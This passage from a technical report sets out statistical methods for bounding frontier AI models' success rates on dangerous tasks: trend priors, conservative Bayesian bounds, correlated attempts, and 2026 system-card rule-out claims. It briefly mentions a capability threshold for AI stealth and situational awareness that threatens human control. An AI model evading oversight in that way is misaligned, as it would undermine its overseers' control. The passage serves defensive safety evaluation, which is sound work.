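where $\beta$ is the drop in log-odds per doubling. With a horizon of 2 hours and $\beta=0.7$, the model succeeds 80% of the time on tasks of about 30 minutes and 5% of the time on tasks of about 37 hours. Researchers normally report horizons at 50% or 80%, whereas an inability argument depends on the far end of the curve, where success is rare and the data are thinnest.

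A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score instead. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks with the formula

$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big),$$

where $C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty, $\alpha_b$ how sharply scores rise with capability, and $\sigma$ the function that turns log-odds into a probability. This is item response theory applied to whole benchmarks rather than single questions. Because the benchmarks share models, the index can compare two models that never took the same test.

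To apply the index to a dangerous task, an evaluator would need the task's difficulty on the same scale, which cannot be estimated if every model fails the task. Ho and colleagues suspect that their method already overstates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models do well on them. That error would make a prior too low. It is safer to convert the index to a time horizon and measure the task by how long it takes a human. In their data, the horizon in minutes is about $\exp(3.69\,C_m - 4.58)$, a fit that accounts for 85% of the variance in log horizons. It gives GPT-4 a horizon of 3.8 minutes, close to METR's figure.

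### From a trend to an upper bound

The procedure has four steps, shown here with invented numbers.

1. **Predict the model's horizon.** The best model of six months ago had a 50% horizon of 50 minutes, and horizons have doubled every 4.7 months. The trend predicts about 2 hours for the new model. Past forecasts at this range missed by about one doubling, so the forecast error has a standard deviation of one doubling.
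2. **Convert the horizon to a success rate.** The dangerous task would take a human expert 20 hours, which is 3.3 doublings above the predicted horizon. At 0.7 per doubling, the log-odds are −2.3 and the success rate is 9%. If the horizon is really 1 hour, the rate is 5%, and if it is 4 hours, the rate is 16%.
3. **Add the scatter between tasks.** Some 20-hour tasks are much easier for AI systems than others. Hardy and colleagues' results implied a standard deviation of about 2.1 in log-odds between tasks in one benchmark, and task length would explain part of that. Suppose 1.5 remains. The forecast error contributes 0.7, so the total is $\sqrt{0.7^2+1.5^2}$, or 1.66.
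4. **Fit a beta distribution and update it.** The prior on the log-odds is now normal with mean −2.3 and standard deviation 1.66. It implies an average success rate of 17% and a standard deviation of 19 percentage points, and Beta(0.47, 2.35) matches both. After ten failures it becomes Beta(0.47, 12.35), whose 95% upper bound is 14%.

The average of 17% is higher than the typical task's 9% because a few easy tasks raise it. If an evaluator fits the straight line to pooled results from many tasks, however, the 9% is already an average over 20-hour tasks, and adding scatter around it counts the scatter twice. The center of the prior then has to be below 9% so that the average stays near 9%.

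The 14% bound is also the exact confidence bound for 20 failures in a row. The prior therefore lowers the bound as much as ten more observed failures would, although its strength, $a+b$, is only 2.8 attempts. This is possible because $a$ is below 1, as it is in the Jeffreys prior. The trend itself provides no evidence for such a low $a$, which follows from the assumed scatter.

Leaving out the scatter does the most damage when a task seems far out of reach:

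| Task and sources of uncertainty | 95% bound before any attempts | Bound after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|
| 20-hour task, forecast error only | 24% | 15% |
| 20-hour task, forecast error and scatter | 60% | 14% |
| 200-hour task, forecast error only | 2.9% | 2.7% |
| 200-hour task, forecast error and scatter | 13% | 5.7% |

If the prior leaves out scatter around the trend, the trend alone puts the success rate on the 200-hour task below 3%. The ten attempts barely change that estimate, so an evaluator who reports 2.7% is mostly reporting the trend's prediction. A prior that includes scatter allows that this task might suit the model unusually well, so the failures have a substantial effect on the estimate.

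### How far the result depends on the curve

Nguyen and Fithian tested the straight-line assumption by refitting METR's results for 26 AI systems with a flexible curve shared by all of them. Difficulty rose roughly in line with the logarithm of human time over most of the range but was almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The flexible curves predicted results on left-out task families better than the straight line did on all twelve of the study's measures, though for most individual systems the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

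A prior can be badly wrong in the flat region. Suppose a small model has a 5-minute horizon and the dangerous task takes a person 30 minutes. The straight line with a slope of 0.7 gives a success rate of 14%, but if 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult than 5-minute ones, the true rate is not far below 50%.

For the strongest systems, the straight and flexible curves were nearly the same, so the choice between them matters less for a model with a time horizon of hours. But METR's longest tasks take about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason why longer tasks should follow the same line. The flexible curves' advantage was also clearest at success rates above about 40%, so it helps little in setting a bound of a few percent.

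The same study shows why the scatter should be wide. All of a system's runs on a task agreed 83% of the time, compared with the roughly 60% expected if each run succeeded independently at the rate the straight line gives for the task's length. Part of the variation is shared within families of tasks, which tend to be easy or hard together. An evaluator who has tested the model on closely related tasks can estimate the family's effect, but the prior for a dangerous task from an unfamiliar family should include the scatter between families as well as between tasks.

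Human completion times are another weak point. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis while allowing for errors in those times. Doubling times changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error as large as the variation between people would shift every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That is 1.2 doublings, more than the forecast error assumed in the worked example. The formula uses only the ratio of task length to horizon, so much of this error cancels if the evaluator timed people on the dangerous task in the same way. It does not cancel if the 20-hour task length is an expert's guess.

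In some fields, the time a task takes humans barely predicts whether an AI will succeed at it. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's own finding of a low correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and a later study with similar results across a broad range of work tasks. An evaluator should check the relationship on easier tasks in the same field before basing a prior on it.

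### How well trends have held

Recent forecasts have mostly been too low. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it estimated a doubling time of 4.7 months since late 2024. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

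The choice between the two doubling times makes a fairly small difference over a short forecast. In the worked example, the 8-month doubling time would have given a predicted horizon of 84 minutes instead of 2 hours, and a typical success rate of 6% instead of 9%. The models that beat both trends are a greater problem, because a forecast from either trend would have been too low for them.

AISI had checked how much its estimate depended on any one model, and the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when a single model was dropped. This narrow range shows that the fit to past models was stable, but it does not measure forecast error. An evaluator who used it as a forecast range would have been far too confident about the next two models.

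AISI's suite also had few difficult tasks left. Only six take experts eight hours or more, and the longest takes 12. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even under a low cap of 2.5 million tokens, which AISI uses to keep results comparable over time. Such results show that a model's ability exceeds what the suite can measure, but not by how much. METR's public series of horizons, which Nguyen and Fithian analyzed, ends with Claude Mythos in May 2026, so a prior for a model released now has to extrapolate beyond it.

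Individual forecasters have made the same error. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) reviewed her prediction from seven weeks earlier that the best 50% horizon on METR's software tasks would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. Her 20th and 80th percentiles were 15 and 40 hours. She had already raised her median above the long-run trend, which implied somewhat less than 20 hours. In February, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, and she raised her year-end guess to over 100 hours.

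Her original range implies a standard deviation of about 0.84 doublings, and her new guess is at least two doublings above the old median. The revision is a judgement rather than a measured outcome, but it was large for someone who follows the data closely. Even the February measurement had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so the starting point of any extrapolation was uncertain by more than three doublings.

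Longer series show an earlier break. Ho and colleagues found that the best models gained 0.55 index units a year overall (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), equivalent to a horizon doubling about every four months. When they allowed one change of slope, the rate rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in April 2024. Epoch AI dates a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizons to October 2024. Ho and colleagues also deliberately picked September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived, and found that a straight line fitted then would have slightly underestimated the following year's models.

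Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI capability. For three measures, the best fit was a separate line for reasoning models, with a one-time jump and a slope two to three times steeper. The fourth, built from a test that gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration. The three measures that accelerated cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models heavily. A trend from those fields may be too fast for a dangerous task whose success is hard to check automatically, but about right for breaking into a computer, where success is obvious.

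### A break in pretraining loss

The sharpest recent break in trend is in pretraining loss, a measure further removed from any task. It measures how badly a model, before reinforcement learning, predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examined 13 OpenAI models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times faster.

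An evaluator cannot read a success rate from a trend in loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Over much of that period, from GPT-4 to GPT-5, Ho and colleagues' index rose by about one unit, or a nearly 50-fold increase in time horizon by their conversion. A prior based on loss would have missed nearly all of that increase. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on reinforcement learning.

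Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports the opposite discrepancy, in which OpenAI's loss shows a break but neither Epoch AI's capability index nor METR's shows a matching one. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output, which affects benchmark scores but not loss. The size of the break is uncertain, ranging from four to ten times depending on how one fits the lines, and the speed-up in Anthropic's loss seems less clear.

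In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, and when it succeeded, two years of accumulated research and spare computing power produced gains within months. If so, the steep line is a delayed catch-up and should flatten. This explanation fits the known history well, and seven months of data are not enough to rule it out.

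Under both explanations, whether or not the new slope lasts, models trained since February 2026 have better foundations than the old line would predict. Later training may turn that into abilities the indices do not yet reflect. When setting a prior, loss is therefore a reason to expect forecasts from the other measures to be too low, but it does not show by how much.

### What a trend adds to ten failures

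The case for using a trend is strongest when there are few attempts. Ten failures do little to distinguish a model with a 9% success rate from one with a 0.1% rate, but a trend can help. If the model's predicted horizon is within a few doublings of the task's length, a prior with most of its weight near zero contradicts a large body of evidence about similar tasks. An evaluator who uses such a prior should explain why this task is different.

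A capability trend can give a poor prior for a particular task because it describes an average over many tasks, and averages are smoother than their parts. Ho and colleagues found that their index underestimated Claude models on a coding benchmark and overestimated them on one that uses images, while several Gemini models showed the reverse. Each developer's general score was accurate enough, but it would have given the wrong prior for both kinds of task. A sudden gain on a single skill may not show up in the general measure at all.

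In the worked example, scatter between tasks accounts for 82% of the prior's variance and forecast error for the other 18%. Even a perfect forecast of the model's horizon would reduce the total standard deviation only from 1.66 to 1.5. A trend can therefore justify saying that a task is plausibly within reach, but setting a low upper bound for a specific task requires either many more failures or evidence about that task.

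### Forecasting sudden gains

*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) is the most careful attempt so far to predict when a particular skill will appear. It studies induction, the ability to continue a sequence by copying what followed it earlier in the text, in very small language models trained on artificial languages. Induction appears abruptly, and earlier interpretability research had found that a component that attends to the previous token forms first.

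Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random starting point. When the earlier component formed almost perfectly predicted when induction would appear (a rank correlation of 0.977), a median of 975 training steps ahead, or about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. In these models, partial success at the copying task before the jump was unrelated to when the full skill appeared.

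Forecast intervals 300 steps wide contained the true time for all 15 models held back for testing. Without changing the rule further, Howe then tested it on new configurations, and it covered 10 of 10 and 9 of 10 cases. The method also had to avoid forecasting the skill when it could not develop. In one artificial language, the early component was useful for other reasons, and the simple rule gave a false alarm on all ten models that Howe had blocked from learning induction. Also requiring early signs of copying removed the false alarms.

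Howe says the study, which covers one skill in tiny networks, does not establish any of this for frontier models. Nobody knows the precursor components for most dangerous capabilities, and a developer trains a frontier model once, without blocked versions for measuring false alarms. Changing the learning rate or batch size stretched the warning period by a factor of about 2.3, so Howe replaced the fixed delay with a proportional one. That version covered all five new cases, but the proportion is unexplained and might differ for other skills.

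General measures detect a change of pace only after it has begun. Ho and colleagues simulated a sudden doubling in the rate of progress and found that their index could detect it within two or three months under moderate noise. When they simulated steady progress, the same method falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average. The method is good enough to prompt further testing, but a developer may release a new checkpoint before it detects an acceleration.

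### Widening the prior with past forecast errors

The prior's forecast error should be estimated from the errors of past forecasts, not from how closely the trend line fits the models used to draw it. Epoch AI's comparison of curves measures such errors. It fits each curve to the models available at some past date, predicts the later ones, then moves the date forward and repeats, recording the errors of forecasts 3 to 12 months ahead. Epoch AI uses these errors to choose between curves, but an evaluator can use them directly as the prior's forecast error, taking those from forecasts that looked as far ahead as the forecast for the new model.

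Suppose five past six-month forecasts had errors of −0.2, 0.4, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6 doublings, where a positive error means the model was better than predicted. The root-mean-square error is 1.0 doubling, the value in the worked example. But four of the five forecasts were too low, and the average error is 0.8 doublings. A prior centered on the trend line does not correct for this bias.

Widening the prior does not work as a precaution after a run of failed attempts. In the next table, the prior for the 20-hour task varies and the scatter stays at 1.5.

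| Center of the forecast | Forecast error, in doublings | Bound before any attempts | Bound after 10 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 1 | 60% | 14% |
| 2 hours | 2 | 74% | 13% |
| 4 hours | 1 | 75% | 17% |
| 8 hours | 1 | 86% | 20% |

Doubling the forecast error raises the bound before the test but slightly lowers it afterward, for the same reason that a very wide prior on the log-odds gives a low bound. To allow for a break in the trend, the evaluator therefore has to move the center of the prior up. Correcting for the average miss of 0.8 doublings puts the predicted horizon at about 3.5 hours and the bound at about 17%. Five errors are too few to estimate the average miss well, especially if several forecasts straddled the same break, so an evaluator with a short record should also calculate the bound with the center moved up by the largest past miss.

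If the new model is already available, the evaluator can replace most of the forecast with a measurement. Ten failures on the 20-hour task are a poor test for a break from the trend, because they lower a 20% prior probability that the horizon is 8 hours, rather than 2, only to 10%. On a typical 4-hour task, the model would succeed 67% of the time with an 8-hour horizon and 33% of the time with a 2-hour horizon. Running a few dozen harmless 4-hour tasks once each would usually show which horizon is closer to the truth, and would cost less than learning the same thing from more 20-hour attempts.

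## Testing the bound against other priors and reporting it

Most pooled bounds depend on a complete prior distribution, but evaluators can rarely defend more than one or two facts about it. They may have good grounds to think that a system's success rate on a task is probably below 1%, but none for saying how the remaining probability is spread. Conservative Bayesian inference, which reliability engineers developed for safety-critical software, considers every prior consistent with the beliefs the evaluator can defend and reports the lowest posterior confidence that any of these priors gives.

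### The worst case over every prior that fits

Suppose the evaluator gives probability $t$ to a success rate of at most $e$, and wants to claim that the rate is at most $b$, where $b > e$. The system then fails $n$ times. Two choices determine the worst prior.

1. The probability $t$ has to lie somewhere between 0 and $e$. A run of failures is least likely at $e$ itself, so putting all of $t$ there gives the claim the least support.
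2. The remaining $1-t$ can lie anywhere above $e$. Any of it between $e$ and $b$ would support the claim, so the worst prior puts it all above $b$. Just above $b$ is the worst place, because the failures count least against it there.

Bayes' rule then gives the worst-case confidence that the rate is at most $b$:

$$\frac{t(1-e)^n}{t(1-e)^n+(1-t)(1-b)^n}.$$

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, prove a more general version that also covers tests in which the event being bounded has occurred.

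With $t=0.5$, $e=1\%$ and $b=10\%$, each failure multiplies the odds in favor of the claim by $0.99/0.9$, or 1.1. Ten failures raise the worst-case confidence from 50% to 72%, and the 31st failure takes it past 95%. The next table keeps $e$ at 1% and varies $t$.

| Prior probability that the rate is at most 1% | Worst-case 95% bound after 10 failures | Failures needed for a bound of 10% |
|---|---|---|
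| 10% | 41% | 54 |
| 50% | 26% | 31 |
| 80% | 15% | 17 |
| 90% | 8.1% | 8 |

An evaluator who starts at 50% ends up almost exactly at the 26% confidence bound, which needs no prior. The prior with half its probability at exactly zero and the other half uniform gave a bound of 4.5% from the same ten failures. That bound was low mostly because much of the uniform half lay on success rates of 30% or more, which ten failures nearly rule out. An evaluator who can defend only the half near zero therefore cannot justify the 4.5% bound.

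Strong prior evidence can also reduce the testing needed. Zhao and colleagues use the method to calculate how many miles a self-driving car must drive without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it is as safe as a human driver. The standard confidence calculation requires 275 million miles. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car is a hundred times safer than a human needs 69 million, while one who is 10% sure needs 476 million.

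The method can never support a bound below $e$, however long the run of failures, because the stated belief doesn't specify how probability is distributed below that value. An evaluator who can defend only the statement "95% sure that the rate is below 5.9%" still has a bound of 5.9% after a thousand failures. A single success also reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, because all of the probability $t$ might have been at a rate of exactly zero. The success rules out that rate, leaving only the probability above $b$. To avoid this, the evaluator has to defend a further belief, such as a minimum success rate.

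### Are worst-case priors too implausible to use?

A worst-case prior may allow only two success rates, such as exactly 1% and just above 10%, though nobody believes those are the only possibilities. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, call such priors "degenerate" because they make most values of the rate impossible. They argue that the constraints, not the worst-case prior, represent the assessor's beliefs, and that the prior is a cautious reading of those constraints. They also respond to the objection that a confidence of zero must be too conservative, saying that the method can only be as conservative as the assessor's limited beliefs and observations allow.

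This is a good reply as long as the evaluator has stated every belief they can defend. An evaluator who finds the worst case absurd has usually left out something they know, and can add it. In the example with $t=0.5$, suppose the evaluator can also defend an 80% prior probability that the rate is at most 10%. The worst-case confidence after ten failures then rises from 72% to 89%, and reaching 95% takes 21 failures instead of 31. Salako and Muhammad note that as the stated beliefs become more detailed, the worst case converges on the answer from a complete prior.

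Their main contribution is an explicit solution for a different question, the worst-case chance that software will get through its next $m$ runs without failing, given any number of stated intervals and any number of past failures. In their example, 4,602 test runs without a failure support a 99% chance that the next 46 will also pass, if the prior is uniform. They then kept only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges of failure rates: below one in a million, between one in a million and one in 10,000, and above one in 10,000. In the worst case consistent with those probabilities, the same conclusion required 46,861 runs, about ten times as many. So most of the apparent strength of the original 4,602 runs came from the exact shape of the uniform prior, which few assessors would defend in detail.

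The method still requires a justified prior. Salako and Muhammad acknowledge that when the required reliability is very high, the stated beliefs strongly influence the result, and that how best to elicit them remains an open question. In the table above, raising $t$ from 50% to 90% cuts the bound from 26% to 8.1%. But $t$ is a single number with a plain meaning, so other people can challenge it, and a track record on similar tasks could support it.

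### Doubt about independence

The formula assumes that attempts are independent. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, find that this assumption can make claims based on a clean test record extremely optimistic. For example, attempts at a dangerous task might all depend on one faulty tool and so succeed or fail together. A system with a 10% success rate then has a 90% chance of failing every attempt, however many there are.

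Suppose the evaluator who gives 50% to rates of at most 1% also gives 5% to the possibility that all the attempts share one outcome. The worst-case confidence in a 10% bound is 69% after ten failures, peaks at 87% after about 43, and falls to 80% after 100. Even at a 1% success rate, an unbroken run of failures becomes less likely as the number of attempts grows. If all the attempts share one outcome, the run is equally likely at any length, so this explanation becomes more probable as the failures accumulate.

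The same researchers describe this effect in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022). It reflects the possibility that the tests are unrepresentative, or that the check that decides whether each test passed is missing some failures. The researchers also find that the decline disappears if the assessor can defend a positive probability that the rate is exactly zero. In the example, if the whole 50% is put at zero, confidence plateaus at 92%, still short of 95%. More attempts in the same setup can't close that gap. The evaluator has to rebuild the setup independently, or run a system known to be able to do the task and confirm that the setup registers its success.

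### What a 95% bound leaves out

An attacker can usually try many times, so the chance of at least one success in a series of attempts often matters more than the rate for a single attempt. Calculating it means averaging over the whole posterior. With a uniform prior and $n$ failures, the chance of at least one success in $m$ further attempts is

$$1-\frac{n+1}{n+m+1} = \frac{m}{n+m+1}.$$

After ten failures, the chance of at least one success in the next 100 attempts is 100/111, or 90%. The table compares four priors.

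| Prior | 95% bound after 10 failures | Chance of a success in 100 more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 24% | 90% |
| Jeffreys | 17% | 70% |
| Beta(1, 49) | 5.0% | 63% |
| Half at exactly zero, half uniform | 4.5% | 7.5% |

The last two priors give nearly the same bound but very different predictions. Under Beta(1, 49), the likely success rates are around 1% or 2%, high enough for a success within 100 attempts. Under the prior with half its probability at zero, the posterior probability that the system can never succeed is 92%. A reader who sees only "below 5%" cannot tell which of these the evaluator believes.

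Under a uniform prior, an evaluator would need to have seen 1,899 failures and no successes to be 95% sure that the next 100 attempts will all fail.

The 7.5% is also sensitive to the prior. If the evaluator can justify only putting half the probability at zero, the worst case puts the other half at a success rate of about 3%, and the chance of a success in 100 attempts rises to 40%. The worst prior for this prediction differs from the worst prior for a bound. For instance, if half the probability is at or below 1%, the worst prior for a 10% bound gives a 74% chance of a success in 100 attempts, but another prior that fits the same belief gives 78%. Zhao and colleagues warn that reusing the worst prior from one question for another always errs toward optimism, so an evaluator has to redo the calculation for each quantity reported.

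### The newborn-screening example

Winkler and colleagues object to conservative inputs on broader grounds, using the example of co-author James Smith's newborn daughter, Casey. She was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 negative results. The suspected disorder affected roughly one newborn in 250,000. The chance that Casey had it depended mainly on the test's false-positive rate, and there had been no false positives before her result.

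Smith, Winkler and Fryback (2000), in *The First Positive*, show how the probability that Casey, a baby who tested positive, had the disorder depends on the assumed false-positive rate. If the rate is zero, Casey certainly had it. If the rate is 3 in 13,000, the upper bound given by the rule of three, the probability is only 1.7%. Using the upper bound makes a positive result easier to dismiss, so a figure that seems cautious about the test can raise the risk of missing a sick baby.

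Their own analysis used a Beta(1, 999) prior, based on what they knew of the test and on conversations with its developers. After 13,000 negatives, the expected false-positive rate was 1 in 14,000, which gives a 5.3% chance of the disorder, three times the "conservative" answer. A stronger prior put the chance at about 0.9%, and one centered on a lower rate put it at about 11%. Follow-up tests showed that Casey was healthy, which rules out only the 100% figure.

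Winkler and colleagues conclude that analysts should be candid rather than conservative, putting all their information into the prior and reporting the whole posterior, because nobody can know in advance which direction will be cautious in a later calculation.

The same reversal can happen in an inability argument. Suppose an evaluator thinks it equally likely that a model can do a dangerous task sometimes or not at all, and then sees it fail ten times. Assuming that a capable model would succeed more often makes these failures stronger evidence of inability, even though the assumption sounds cautious because it credits a dangerous model with more skill. If a capable model would succeed 24% of the time, it would rarely fail ten times in a row, so the probability that this one is capable drops from 50% to 6%. If a capable model would succeed only 5% of the time, the probability drops only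 to 37%.

Kaur recommends measuring that rate with a positive control, a reference model known to have the capability. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often the test procedure detects the capability in them.

### When one conservative bound is the right choice

Deciding whether to release a model means comparing one number with a threshold, and the cautious direction is known, unlike when the number is an input to a further calculation. Kaur shows how to put the caution into the threshold. If releasing a dangerous model would be $L$ times as bad as an unnecessary delay, release is justified only when the odds that the model is dangerous are at most 1 to $L$. A regulator who sets $L$ at 100 and starts from even odds needs evidence that shifts them by a factor of 100. When the evidence has to distinguish a 10% success rate from a 1% rate, a shift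 that large takes 49 failures on the task, while ten failures shift the odds only by a factor of 2.6.

This fits Winkler and colleagues' advice, since the probabilities reflect actual beliefs and the asymmetry goes into the losses. But it still requires everyone to accept the starting odds. In most safety decisions, the developer chooses the prior and also gains from the release. A developer can sincerely hold a prior that is far too low, and a regulator who doesn't share it has no reason to accept the posterior. The unpooled bound of 26% avoids this problem, as does taking the worst case over a few priors that both sides accept.

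The release decision should therefore be based on a conservative bound, chosen before testing. Any further calculation, such as an attacker's chance of success over many attempts or the expected harm, should use the full posterior. Using the bound there would repeat the mistake in the screening example.

### How developers worded rule-out claims in 2026

Developers usually use a model's system card, the safety report they publish with it, to state that the model has not reached a dangerous capability level. In 2026, they mostly presented these rule-outs as overall judgements. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1, concludes "with some uncertainty" that the model "falls short of the CB-2 threshold", which concerns replacing the rare experts needed to develop novel chemical or biological weapons. In June, Anthropic had reached the same conclusion about Claude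 Mythos 5 but called it "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". MCNAIR, which reviewed the public evidence on Mythos 5.1, points out that the determination depends heavily on labour-intensive evaluations.

Some claims about a model's capability rest on comparison with a stronger model. Anthropic ruled out a dangerous level of automated AI research for Claude Sonnet 5 because it was less capable than Claude Mythos 5 on every automated evaluation. A stronger model's failures are evidence about a weaker one, but even a little doubt about the ranking means more testing is needed. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for such cases. Suppose an evaluator is 90% sure beforehand that the stronger model's success rate on a task is at most 1%. Eight failures by that model then support a 10% bound for it. If the weaker model is certainly no more capable, the same eight failures support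 that bound for it too. If the evaluator is only 99% sure of the ranking, the weaker model needs three failures of its own, and at 80% it needs 21.

OpenAI relied more directly on failed tests when it judged that GPT-5.6 had not reached Critical, the company's highest cybersecurity level. In testing, the models could not carry out autonomous attacks from end to end. GPT-6 Astra, released in September, was OpenAI's first model to reach that level, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Astra's result is consistent with the judgement about GPT-5.6, but it shows how soon such a claim can stop applying to a developer's newest model.

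Developers can also treat a dangerous capability as present until evidence rules it out. In 2025, OpenAI said it lacked definitive evidence that GPT-5 could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, but applied the safeguards for that level anyway. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) defines capability levels at which models could pose severe risks. A model reaches one of these levels, concerning stealth and situational awareness, if significant damage to human control "cannot be ruled out". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the document, calls this definition vague and says it is unclear which evaluations would show whether a model meets it. A stated probability would help, because no number of failed attempts can completely rule out a small success rate.

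According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the safety policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight than earlier versions did on ruling capabilities in or out, and more on an overall assessment of risk. That may suit the evidence better, but it makes it harder to check how any one set of failures affected the assessment.

None of these statements includes an upper bound on a success rate, and outsiders can seldom calculate one from published results. Kaur's preliminary audit, from July 2026, covered nine public documents about frontier models. Only one result in them came with exact numbers of both harmful outcomes and trials, and none came with the information about correlation needed to interpret it. Without these counts, "unable to do the task in testing" could describe ten failures, which give a bound of 26%, or 300, which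 give 1%.

### A report that another person can check

Even exact counts can mislead if they refer to different things. Kaur's example is Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reported harmful answers on 4 of 328 prompts. That gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the share of prompts that can produce a harmful answer. But the testers sampled five answers per prompt, and the card does not give the number of harmful answers among the 1,640, so readers cannot calculate the rate per answer, which is closer to what users experience. Kaur adds that when an expert adapts each prompt to the previous response, the whole session counts as one trial, even if it contains a hundred prompts.

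Kaur proposes a template with 22 entries for each category of harm. A much shorter template would let a reader recalculate a pooled capability bound. The table shows this shorter template filled in for the suite of 20 tasks with ten failures each, assuming the safety argument needs every success rate to be at most 10%.

| Entry | Running example |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Success rate on the most achievable of the 20 tasks, in the tested setup |
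| Counts | 0 successes in 10 attempts on every task, each attempt started afresh |
| Prior | For each task, a 50% chance of Beta(1, 99) and a 50% chance of a uniform prior |
| Source of the prior | Beta(1, 99) from earlier results on similar tasks; the 50% is a judgement |
| One named task | 26% unpooled, 5.6% with this prior |
| Most achievable task | 28% with this prior |
| Range over other priors, most achievable task | 1.5% (complete pooling), 9.6% (Beta(1, 49) for every task), 42% (independent uniform priors) |
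| 100 more attempts at one named task | 52% chance of at least one success |
| Prior that would reverse the decision | At least a 92% chance that each task follows Beta(1, 99) |

The entries for counts should list each task separately when results differ between tasks, and the source of the prior should be specific enough for someone else to find the same data. The range of priors should include ones a critic would choose. When experts disagree, Smith and colleagues suggest reporting all the priors and posteriors, because the same action may be right under all of them, in which case the disagreement doesn't need to be settled.

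In this example, the disagreement has to be settled, because the claim fails under the stated prior, where 28% is well above 10%, but passes under Beta(1, 49) for every task. As the last entry shows, the two sides disagree about how likely each task is to resemble the earlier ones. A 35% prior chance of resemblance was enough for a 10% bound on one task alone, but a 10% bound on the most achievable of the 20 requires a 92% chance for every task.
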